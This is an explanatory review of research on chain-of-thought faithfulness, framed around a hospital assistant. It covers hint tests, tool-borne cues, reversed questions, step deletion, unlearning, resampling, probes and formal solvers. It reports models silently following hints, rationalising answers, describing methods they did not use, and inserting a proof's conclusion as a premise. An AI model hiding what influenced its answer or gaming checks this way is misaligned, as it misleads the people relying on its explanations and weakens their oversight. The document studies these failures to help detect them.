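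Searching for keywords somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the lists include common words such as "expert", "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking than in a short answer. An answer that is just "C" also can't mention an influence. But when an answer leaves out an influence, for whatever reason, a doctor who sees only the answer won't learn about it.

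### Asking the model whether it saw a hint

One remedy is to ask the model what influenced its answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models exam questions with misleading hints and told them only to think step by step. Their responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of trials, the model said it had noticed one. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately leave hints out.

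The data don't support that conclusion, because the 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one of these, a tag wrongly gave "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag, so there was no influence to disclose. Across the main experiment, models followed 1,281 hints and mentioned 899 of them, or 70%, though these figures include trials in which Mehta had told the models to look for hints. The follow-up question is also leading, since anyone who hears it will suspect that there was a hint.

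Mehta counts 382 times when models followed a hint without mentioning it, and lists 317 of these as denied in the follow-up. Yet in the two conditions with a follow-up, models failed only about 33 times to confirm that they had noticed the hint. Either the models in most of the 317 cases admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them, or the counts conflict. If they did deny the influence, asking a model directly usually fails when its displayed reasoning omits the hint, which is when a doctor would need to ask.

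Telling models in advance to report any hints raised the mention rate to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% in another with more kinds of hint. The same instruction produced apparent reports of a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. This figure may be much too high, because the detection program searched for words including "hint" and could have counted replies saying that there were no hints. More troublingly, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta didn't use matched questions in the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Still, a hospital that added such an instruction would need to check that it didn't make the assistant more likely to follow the consultant's note.

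### Cues that arrive through tools

In all these tests the hint is part of the question. A hospital assistant that searches a patient's records will find most of its cues in those records, and few will be as direct as "the answer is C". Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models on questions without a single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue revealed which side the user preferred. It appeared, in the same words, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call that the researchers had written into the conversation. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

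Gema and colleagues counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool than through a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Difficulty in reading the cues can't explain much of this drop, because when 11 of the models were asked only which side a cue favoured, each was right more than 80% of the time.

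A low mention rate does little harm if the model seldom follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also report how often answers follow it silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − mention rate)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 40% of those mention it, 30% of all answers follow it silently. OLMo had a very low mention rate, but it rarely followed cues from tools, so it rarely followed them silently. Still, every model silently followed cues from tools more often than cues in the message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Another grader, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave all 15 models higher mention rates, but the patterns were the same.

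The researchers can't tell whether training has taught models to treat tool results differently or only to report them differently. Either way, the assistant's steps are probably least informative about material it has looked up itself. If an email showing a consultant's fondness for scans shifts a recommendation, the assistant may be less likely to mention the email when it found it in the record than when the doctor pasted it into the question.

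### Contradictions without a planted hint

Exam questions with false metadata are an artificial test, and a model might behave better in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore added no misleading hints to their prompts. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong on one of them.

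Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is further south than the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that the river can't be further south because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern, and it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When the places were reversed, the same reasoning should have led to yes. Instead, the model argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the inconsistency.

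Since any model makes occasional mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a pair as a failure only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. That lean also had to favour the wrong answer on the version the model got wrong. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini failed 13.5%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.4% and DeepSeek-R1 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed only two pairs (0.04%) when it had a small budget for reasoning. It did slightly worse with the largest budget because it sometimes made up facts about questions it had previously declined to answer.

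The researchers suspect that the model first leans towards yes or no and then produces an argument for that answer. Another possible explanation is that a different word order leads the model to recall different facts, and its answer then follows from those facts. Two findings count against this second explanation. The models sometimes kept the facts constant in one version and altered them in the other, and the researchers could partly predict the lean from a model's internal state before any reasoning had begun. They call the evidence preliminary.

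The low rates are encouraging only about contradictions, because a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself in this test, but in Chen and colleagues' test it didn't mention three quarters of the hints it used. Reversed questions are still easy to try, since they require neither a hint nor access to the model's internals. A hospital could ask its assistant whether patient A needs a scan more urgently than patient B, then swap the patients in the question.

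### Comparing influence scores for the answer and the explanation

Influence scores offer another test that doesn't need a hint. If the clinic's name drives the recommendation but has little to do with the production of the explanation, something is wrong with the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank built a measure called CC-SHAP on this idea. It computes Shapley values for every input token twice, for the answer and for the text that explains it. The raw values φ depend on the size of the model's prediction, among other things. To make the answer's values comparable with the explanation's, the method divides the values for each output token by the sum of their absolute sizes:

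rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

The method averages these ratios over all the explanation's tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the answer's ratios and the explanation's. It is 1 if the two patterns are the same and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

Suppose the recommendation's ratios are 0.2 for the weight loss, 0.2 for the haemoglobin value and 0.6 for the clinic's name. If the explanation's ratios are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, CC-SHAP is 0.56. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 0.98.

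CC-SHAP ignores the meaning of the explanation, so its value can be high even when the explanation never mentions the clinic. The clinic's name could lead the model both to recommend a scan and to write five plausible steps in favour of one, and the two sets of scores would then match closely. The measure also has the difficulties of Shapley values, including the need to run the model on texts with pieces missing, and it took about four minutes per example.

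Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with eight existing tests on 11 models, all old and small by current standards. On three sets of questions, average CC-SHAP values ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the inputs that mattered for the answer bore little relation to those that mattered for the explanation. The other tests gave very different results. For one Llama 2 model on a single set of questions, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these methods, including their own, measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it.

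### Omission or misrepresentation

Barez and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion from this literature that a chain of thought can't serve as an explanation unless somebody has verified it. Their four conditions are that the steps matter, the answer depends on them, no critical cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. They sort failures into three types according to which of these conditions the chain of thought breaks.

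| Failure | Example | What they think the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a biased answer | A prompt says that the answer to a trigonometry problem is 4, and the model invents arithmetic that ends in 4 | Nothing, because it actively misleads |
| Silently correcting an error | A step gives the triangle's longest side as 16, and a later one uses the correct 13 | The answer is right, but the route to it may be wrong |
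| Taking a hidden shortcut | A model combines a rough estimate with memorised sums to add 36 and 59, then says it carried the one | It can be useful after validation, because it is incomplete and not false |

The last verdict is too lenient for the example given with it. If a model estimates a sum but its explanation describes carrying digits, the explanation is false even if the sum is right.

Barez and colleagues consider the problem urgent because so much published work relies on chains of thought. Of the papers they examined, 21.7% treated a chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning; 18.6% based a method on it and 3.1% based a safety argument on it. The monthly share of such papers did not fall over the period they studied, although warnings were accumulating.

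Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that most of the evidence of unfaithfulness comes from hint tests, which count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They argue that any readable account has to leave out most of what a network computes, so an explanation that omits the hint may still describe other things that contributed to the answer. They support this with three experiments, mainly on small models, using hints such as a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares that mark the correct option.

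In the first, they tested whether answers depended on the text of chains that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful. Many answers did. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of flagged cases in many settings and in 60% in one. For one Llama model, a test that makes a model unlearn single steps found at least one step that mattered in half or more of the flagged chains it could assess. These results don't really contradict the hint test, because the tests check different conditions on Barez and colleagues' list, and a chain can strongly affect the answer while still omitting a critical cause.

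The second experiment gave the models more chances. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question, kept the *n* that moved to the hint, and counted the *c* among them that mentioned it. The probability that at least one of *k* responses mentions the hint is then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses out of *n*. With the professor hint and 16 responses, this came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With metadata or black squares, extra responses made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava read the rising curve as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

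The curves don't justify that distinction. The chance of at least one mention in *k* responses rises with *k* whenever a single response has any chance of containing one. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 90% of the time. At 0.1% per response, that figure would be under 2% and the curve would look flat. These results are what we would expect if models sometimes mention professors and hardly ever mention metadata. The doctor sees only one response, so a 13% chance of a mention gives little protection.

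Their grader was also inaccurate. Human labels confirmed only 36% of the mentions it reported, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False mentions add up when a single mention among 16 responses is enough to count. The researchers repeated the dependence tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results, so the grader's errors are less of a concern for the first experiment than for the second.

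The third experiment, the most informative, separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written text, using only text that doesn't mention the hint. In the consultant's note example, suppose the model recommends a routine scan with probability 0.10 without the note. If adding the note but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If leaving the note out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote under its influence raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the effect through the text is 0.30. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear effect through the text for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the effect through the text was generally larger for black squares.

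This shows that such text can influence the decision and isn't just added afterwards, but it doesn't make the text a good explanation. An invented argument for a routine scan, given to the model as input, would also make it more likely to recommend one. A doctor who reads that argument may find it persuasive for the same reasons, but still won't know that the consultant's note prompted it.

Barez and colleagues answer in a single sentence that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. That doesn't address the main objection, which is that an omitted hint doesn't show that the rest of a chain is false. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% is not the share of its chains that are true. But in the trigonometry example, the text gave a false account of the order and purpose of its steps, not just an incomplete one. It presented them as leading forwards to the answer. When researchers traced the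 computation inside the model in that example, they found that it had worked backwards from the 4 in the prompt to a step that would produce it.

Whether the steps are incomplete or false matters less to the hospital than to the researchers. In either case, the fact that the steps don't mention the clinic is not evidence that it had no effect. Staff who suspect that it did can change the clinic's name in past letters, run the assistant again and count how many recommendations change.

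## Whether the answer depended on the displayed steps

Changing the clinic's name in past letters tests whether the recommendation depended on the letter. Testing whether it depended on the five displayed steps requires a step intervention, in which a tester deletes, alters or resamples part of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the steps had an influence, though they may still omit the clinic, as the hint tests showed. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the steps may have had no influence or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

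### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, each meant to rule out one way a chain of thought could be unfaithful.

| Change to the chain | Possibility under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off partway and ask for the answer | The model had settled on an answer before the missing steps | The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems |
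| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written | The sets of questions came out in almost the same order |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The choice of words carries hidden information | Accuracy stayed about the same |
| Replace it with rows of dots | The extra computation helps, whatever the text says | The dots did not raise accuracy |

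On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the chain of reasoning. How much the answers depended on the chain was also a poor guide to how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but algebra was the only set where the answers depended on it more. A chain can therefore change a model's answers without making them correct more often.

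These reasoning chains averaged four sentences. The tests measure how much a model depends on its reasoning in general, but a doctor looking at five steps would also want to know which ones mattered.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single sentences from a model's displayed reasoning and asked for the answer again. "Necessity" is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and "sufficiency" is the share of sentences that still produce the original answer. The method requires no access to a model's internals and costs one or two dollars per model and task, so they could apply it to 16 models, many of them commercial. The table shows five of these, tested on labelling film reviews as positive or negative and on school maths.

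| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, but that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 use theirs. Their medical example is a 61-year-old man with acute kidney injury two weeks after a heart procedure. Claude Opus writes 11 steps, including one about a raised count of a type of white blood cell, and diagnoses cholesterol embolisation. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any one step changed this model's answer less than 2% of the time. But in the example, step 11 names the diagnosis, so the model can take its answer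 from there whichever earlier step is deleted.

Repetition can also keep the answer from changing when a step is deleted. GPT-5.4 explained its label for the review "very, very slow" in steps that each made roughly the same point, so deleting one left the others. Basu and Chakraborty argue that such redundancy can't account for the low figures, but their argument reverses an inequality. They reason that if a model has *k* routes to the answer, each sufficient alone, deleting a step changes the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. From GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1%, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. Their bound actually implies that *k* is at most 1,000, so there could be just two routes. With two sufficient routes, deleting a step from one would never change the answer.

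The high figures are doubtful too. A film review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed would repeat its original label about half the time. Given a single sentence, o4-mini repeated its original label 1.6% of the time. Either it almost always switched labels or, more probably, it often gave no label that the software could read. Basu and Chakraborty attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and cite the low scores of Grok-4's reasoning mode as a contrast. But Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how it trained that mode. Basu and Chakraborty classified the mode as lacking such training because of how it behaved, so its scores can't support their explanation.

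Deleting steps also leaves a text that the model would not have written. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removes steps only as long as the remaining chain stays close to the model's normal output, and checks that five new completions still reach the right answer. A stricter limit on unnatural text left more steps in the core treated as essential, so the size of that core depends partly on a setting the tester chooses.

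Other tests also corrupt the content of steps. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini altered a calculation, a fact or a piece of logic, or deleted a step, in the reasoning of 11 leading models. In about a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same, although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye and colleagues measure how far the model's confidence falls after a corruption, which can detect an influence too weak to change the answer.

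### Making the model forget a step

A model can also restore deleted text from memory. If a tester removes the hospital assistant's third step, the model's weights still contain the fact that weight loss with anaemia can point to a bowel tumour. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore remove the knowledge from the weights. They train the model a little more to make the content words of one sentence less likely, then have it answer the question without writing any reasoning. If forgetting at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava applied this unlearning test to chains that omitted a hint.

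Between 22% and 71% of chains passed the unlearning test, across four small models and four sets of questions. With the test that planted mistakes in the text, 16% to 65% passed, and the unlearning figure was higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because a chain can fail even when the answer depended on it. The training may not have erased the right knowledge, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer.

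Another reason the figures may be too high is that unlearning a sentence changed 0.5% to 5% of the answers to other questions from the same set. If the accidental rate is 3% per sentence, a chain of five sentences has a 14% chance of passing by accident. The test also works only for questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. It can show that the knowledge stated in the steps supports the model's direct answer, but not that the model used the written text.

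Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how strongly individual steps supported the answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of making the model unlearn those steps. A step that seems central to the argument to a doctor may have had little effect on the model's answer.

### Running the reasoning again from each step

In resampling, the tester keeps the reasoning up to some point, has the model write the rest many times, and counts the final answers, so no text has to be damaged. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled 100 times at each sentence of 20 maths solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers that followed it with those that followed when the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place.

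With resampling, sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier claim had larger effects than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model and forced an immediate answer, calculations came out as most important. Both results make sense, because an interrupted model can't give a number it hasn't worked out yet, while a model allowed to continue will usually do the calculation anyway once it has chosen a plan. Resampling is the better method for finding out what steered the reasoning.

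As a cross-check, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the change in each later sentence. The two methods agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. The test problems were also ones the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to change the result.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, express the importance of a step as its "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning. If *s* is the question with all the reasoning so far, and *a* the next step, then

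advantage of *a* = P(final answer | *s*, *a*) − P(final answer | *s*)

where "final answer" means the one the model gave originally. Suppose the hospital stops its assistant after step 1 and lets it finish 50 times, and 30 runs recommend an urgent scan. With step 2 added, 40 of 50 runs do. The advantage of step 2 is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Unlike the measure in *Thought Anchors*, which records only how much the spread of answers changed, advantage shows whether the step moved the model towards its answer or away from it.

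With 50 runs on each side, that 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.09, so in a trace of several hundred steps, many would seem important by chance. Du and colleagues look instead for lasting jumps in the probability as the reasoning goes on. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that the jump exceeds 0.1.

One trace, for a competition geometry problem, contains two similar self-checks. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change the chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. Later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a sign error in the point's position and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. A display that labelled both steps "self-check" would not show that the second was the most important step in the solution.

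### Whether a reader can pick out the steps that mattered

Du and colleagues then tested whether a step's importance can be judged from its text. They asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the steps in a small Qwen model's written solutions. They also trained versions of the same four models, called critics, on solutions for which the effects had been measured.

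Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a rater who flagged nothing would be right about 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used a score that is high only when a rater finds the rare consequential steps without raising many false alarms. Random ratings score about 0.02. Even a perfect rater would score below 1 because the measured effects contain chance error, so the researchers estimated a realistic maximum, called the noise ceiling, by comparing one half of the reruns with the other.

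The best untrained judge scored a ninth of the ceiling on the kinds of problems used to train the critics, and a sixth on a set not used in training. Training helped a great deal, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling of roughly 0.6. On solutions with a right answer, they scored 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64.

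Among the 0.5% of steps that the critics rated highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, close to the best possible result, compared with 8% to 16% in right solutions. Some of the success on wrong solutions may come from simply flagging final answers. The consequential step in those solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, where the small model seemed to make up a result, and a critic can learn to flag that step without learning to detect any others.

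Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text doesn't show which step mattered most. A much stronger judge might still find more information there. But a doctor who wants to check the assistant's most important step can't reliably identify it by reading, and this is probably hardest when the recommendation is right.

### An unneeded step can still be true

A step can fail these tests and still describe the reasoning correctly. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets it right on every rerun. The step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, because a different value there might make the answer wrong. But the step's advantage is zero, because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway.

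In the hospital case, the blood results might be so clear that every rerun from step 1 goes on to mention anaemia. Step 2 would then have no advantage, although the recommendation might change if someone rewrote the step to say that the haemoglobin was normal. Deletion can also miss step 2, because step 3 mentions anaemia too and the information is still there. If weight loss alone were enough for the model to recommend a scan, the answer would be overdetermined, and even removing every mention of anaemia would not change it. The sentence about anaemia is not false in any of these cases.

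Du and colleagues found that when they let the smallest Qwen model write a long chain, the share of solutions with a high chance of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. The model wrote a whole new chain in every rerun from the first step, so the result shows that it would reliably reach the right answer by reasoning, not that it could have done without the reasoning. Du and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

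### Settling on an answer early and writing on

Studies that stop a model partway through its reasoning give better evidence that models reach answers early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished reasoning. They trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's internal state, forced the model to answer immediately, and used another language model to check whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

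On general-knowledge exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe had assigned more than 90% probability to the eventual answer before the first word. That probability stayed at 90% or above throughout 215 of 522 responses. A user would read this text as deliberation, although it made no visible difference to the outcome.

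On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy through the text. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the general questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227 respectively, so even on hard questions some of its text lagged behind its internal state.

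They also argue that sudden realisations and changes of course are genuine, since these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. Their counts are less clear, because such moments made up 4.5% of the steps in less confident responses and still 2.0% in responses where the probe was confident throughout. The moments also didn't reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's reading. A "wait" in the displayed text therefore makes real uncertainty more likely but doesn't establish it.

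Studies using other methods also show that answers depend more on the text when the question is hard for the model. Du and colleagues found a consequential step in nearly all solutions to olympiad-level problems, but less often in solutions to school maths. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear signal or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, necessity rose from 3% to 35% when the signals conflicted. The assistant's answer is thus more likely to depend on its displayed steps when a patient's findings conflict than in a textbook case. However, the screen doesn't show whether the case was hard for the model, and a case that is hard for a doctor may be easy for the model.

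How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how the model was trained. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that models gave before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

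They combined this with a hint test and found that the chains that disclosed the hint were not necessarily the ones that influenced the answer. In some of the imitating models, chains that never mentioned the hint still moved the model steadily towards the hinted answer. In one reinforcement-trained model, chains that acknowledged the hint had almost no influence, because the model's confidence in the hinted answer was already high before it wrote anything. Du and colleagues found something similar with 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of a small model's responses contained a consequential step. With a hint about who was in the wrong, this fell to 15%, because the hint had mostly decided the answer before the model began writing.

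### Tracing the computation inside the model

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the sum that Barez and colleagues use as their example of a hidden shortcut. One pathway estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the carrying method taught in schools.

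A model can evidently learn from human texts how to explain addition and learn to add in some other way. But the model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the answer can't have depended on it. A model that writes out the carrying steps before it answers may well use them.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for what direct and reasoned answers have in common by running five small open models on the same questions with and without written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into a limited number of active features, which they treat as concepts. They then removed the concepts active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell sharply, but barely changed when they removed the same number of randomly chosen features. Some of the concepts that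 mattered never appeared in the written reasoning.

A large fall in the answer's probability is weaker evidence of faithfulness than Wang and colleagues claim. They compare the two runs just before the model gives its answer, and only for questions where both answers agree. Some of the shared concepts may represent that answer, so removing them would lower its probability however the model had reached it. Removing the same number of the most active features had nearly the same effect, which fits this explanation. Their comparison of methods is more useful. The number of concepts the two runs shared barely predicted how much those concepts mattered, so a test that only measures overlap can't replace one that removes the concepts.

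Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for undisclosed dependence between steps. They identify which earlier steps are enough to justify each new one, then measure how much the new step's probability also depends on the rest of the earlier text. In the hospital case, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. If the wording of step 1 strongly affected the probability of step 5 other than through steps 3 and 4, that would count as unfaithful. Unfaithful dependence went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A correct recommendation is therefore little evidence that the steps describe how the model reached it. The measure also takes the question as given, so it wouldn't detect the influence of a clinic's name in the letter.

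### When the test changes the mechanism

All tests that alter a model's displayed steps assume that the model treats the altered text as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found that this can be false. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step and changed one digit in a step. On average, the next number followed from the altered one 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original number about half the time. Such results would usually be taken to mean that the answer depends only partly on the displayed steps, but that conclusion relies on the same assumption.

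When the model continued writing after the change, it usually still reached the right sum. Of 60 continuations that people labelled, 73% explicitly corrected the error. Another 23% reached the right sum without mentioning the error, sometimes by adding an unnecessary step that made the wrong number look intended. Only 3% carried the error through to a wrong sum.

To test whether altering a digit had itself changed how the model worked, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention pattern during unaltered additions and imposed it on runs with an altered digit. For one of the addition steps, the share of runs that followed the altered digit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. Imposing the pattern from other altered runs gave 14.7%, so freezing the attention does not by itself cause the rise. The model apparently uses the written number when nothing is wrong and relies on it less when it doesn't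 fit. If so, the tests with planted errors understate how much models normally rely on their steps.

This result comes from one small model on one easy task, and forcing an attention pattern is itself an intervention that may make the model copy a number it wouldn't otherwise have used. The objection is also weaker against resampling, where the model continues from text it wrote itself. But it applies directly to the edit a hospital would most likely try. If staff change step 2 to say that the patient's haemoglobin is normal and the assistant still recommends the scan, the assistant may have ignored the step all along, or it may have gone back to the blood results because the step contradicted them.

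## Methods for making displayed reasoning more faithful

This ambiguity disappears if the displayed steps themselves compute the answer. Suppose a language model turns the patient's record into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the recommendation. The software has no access to the blood results, so if staff change the program's haemoglobin line to "normal", the recommendation follows from the changed line. Training methods don't guarantee this, because the language model still produces both the text and the answer, and training only makes a connection between them more likely.

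### Programs that a solver runs

*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes a method of the first kind, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023. A language model translates the question into a formal language, such as Python or Datalog (a language for logical rules). A solver, a program that applies fixed rules of inference, then computes the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) adds a final stage in which a language model or a set of rules translates the solver's result back into English.

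For the hospital's patient, the program might be:

- weight_loss = true
- haemoglobin_low = true
- age = 61
- urgent_scan if weight_loss and haemoglobin_low and age > 60

These four lines fully explain how the solver reached "urgent scan", and a doctor can check each of them against the record. They don't explain why the language model wrote them. If the clinic's name led the model to choose this rule over a stricter one, the program won't show it. *Logic-LM* therefore claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

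That condition often fails. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated premises, but not that the premises match the English. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It then reported a false conclusion as true, and a language model that checked the translation missed the mistake.

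Kim and colleagues found little sign that the models distorted the premises to make a proof work when they wrote the translation and the proof together. When the researchers fixed the translation first and then asked for the proof, GPT-5 added premises of its own 107 times in about 900 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself, as if the hospital's program contained the line "urgent_scan = true". Comparing the fixed translation with the version used in the proof catches this. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but it made its mistakes while writing that translation, when there was no earlier version to compare it with.

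A correct translation can also be too strict to be useful. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared solvers with language models on legal reasoning. The solver often found that the text neither implied nor contradicted a conclusion that the language model said followed from it. The language models were more accurate because they filled gaps in the text with assumptions. Referral letters have similar gaps. If a letter says that the patient's clothes no longer fit, a solver can't infer weight loss unless someone adds a rule for it, and that rule would be wrong if the clothes had become too tight. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logical constraints to cope with translation errors, which presumably weakens the guarantee.

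*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check whether a language model has translated a rule into logic correctly. The model translates the rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In tests on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in meaning as rules that passed. However, a rule can pass if the model makes the same mistake consistently. An English version that changed the rule's meaning could still translate into the same logical statement, although anyone who compared it with the original rule would notice the change.

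*FaithformBench* (2026) turns correct statements into incorrect ones and checks whether they are still incorrect after translation. This matters when the goal is to find errors in a chain of thought. If step 2 contains the false claim that the patient's haemoglobin is normal, and the translator corrects it without flagging the change, the solver will approve reasoning that contained a mistake.

### One claim through Bonsai

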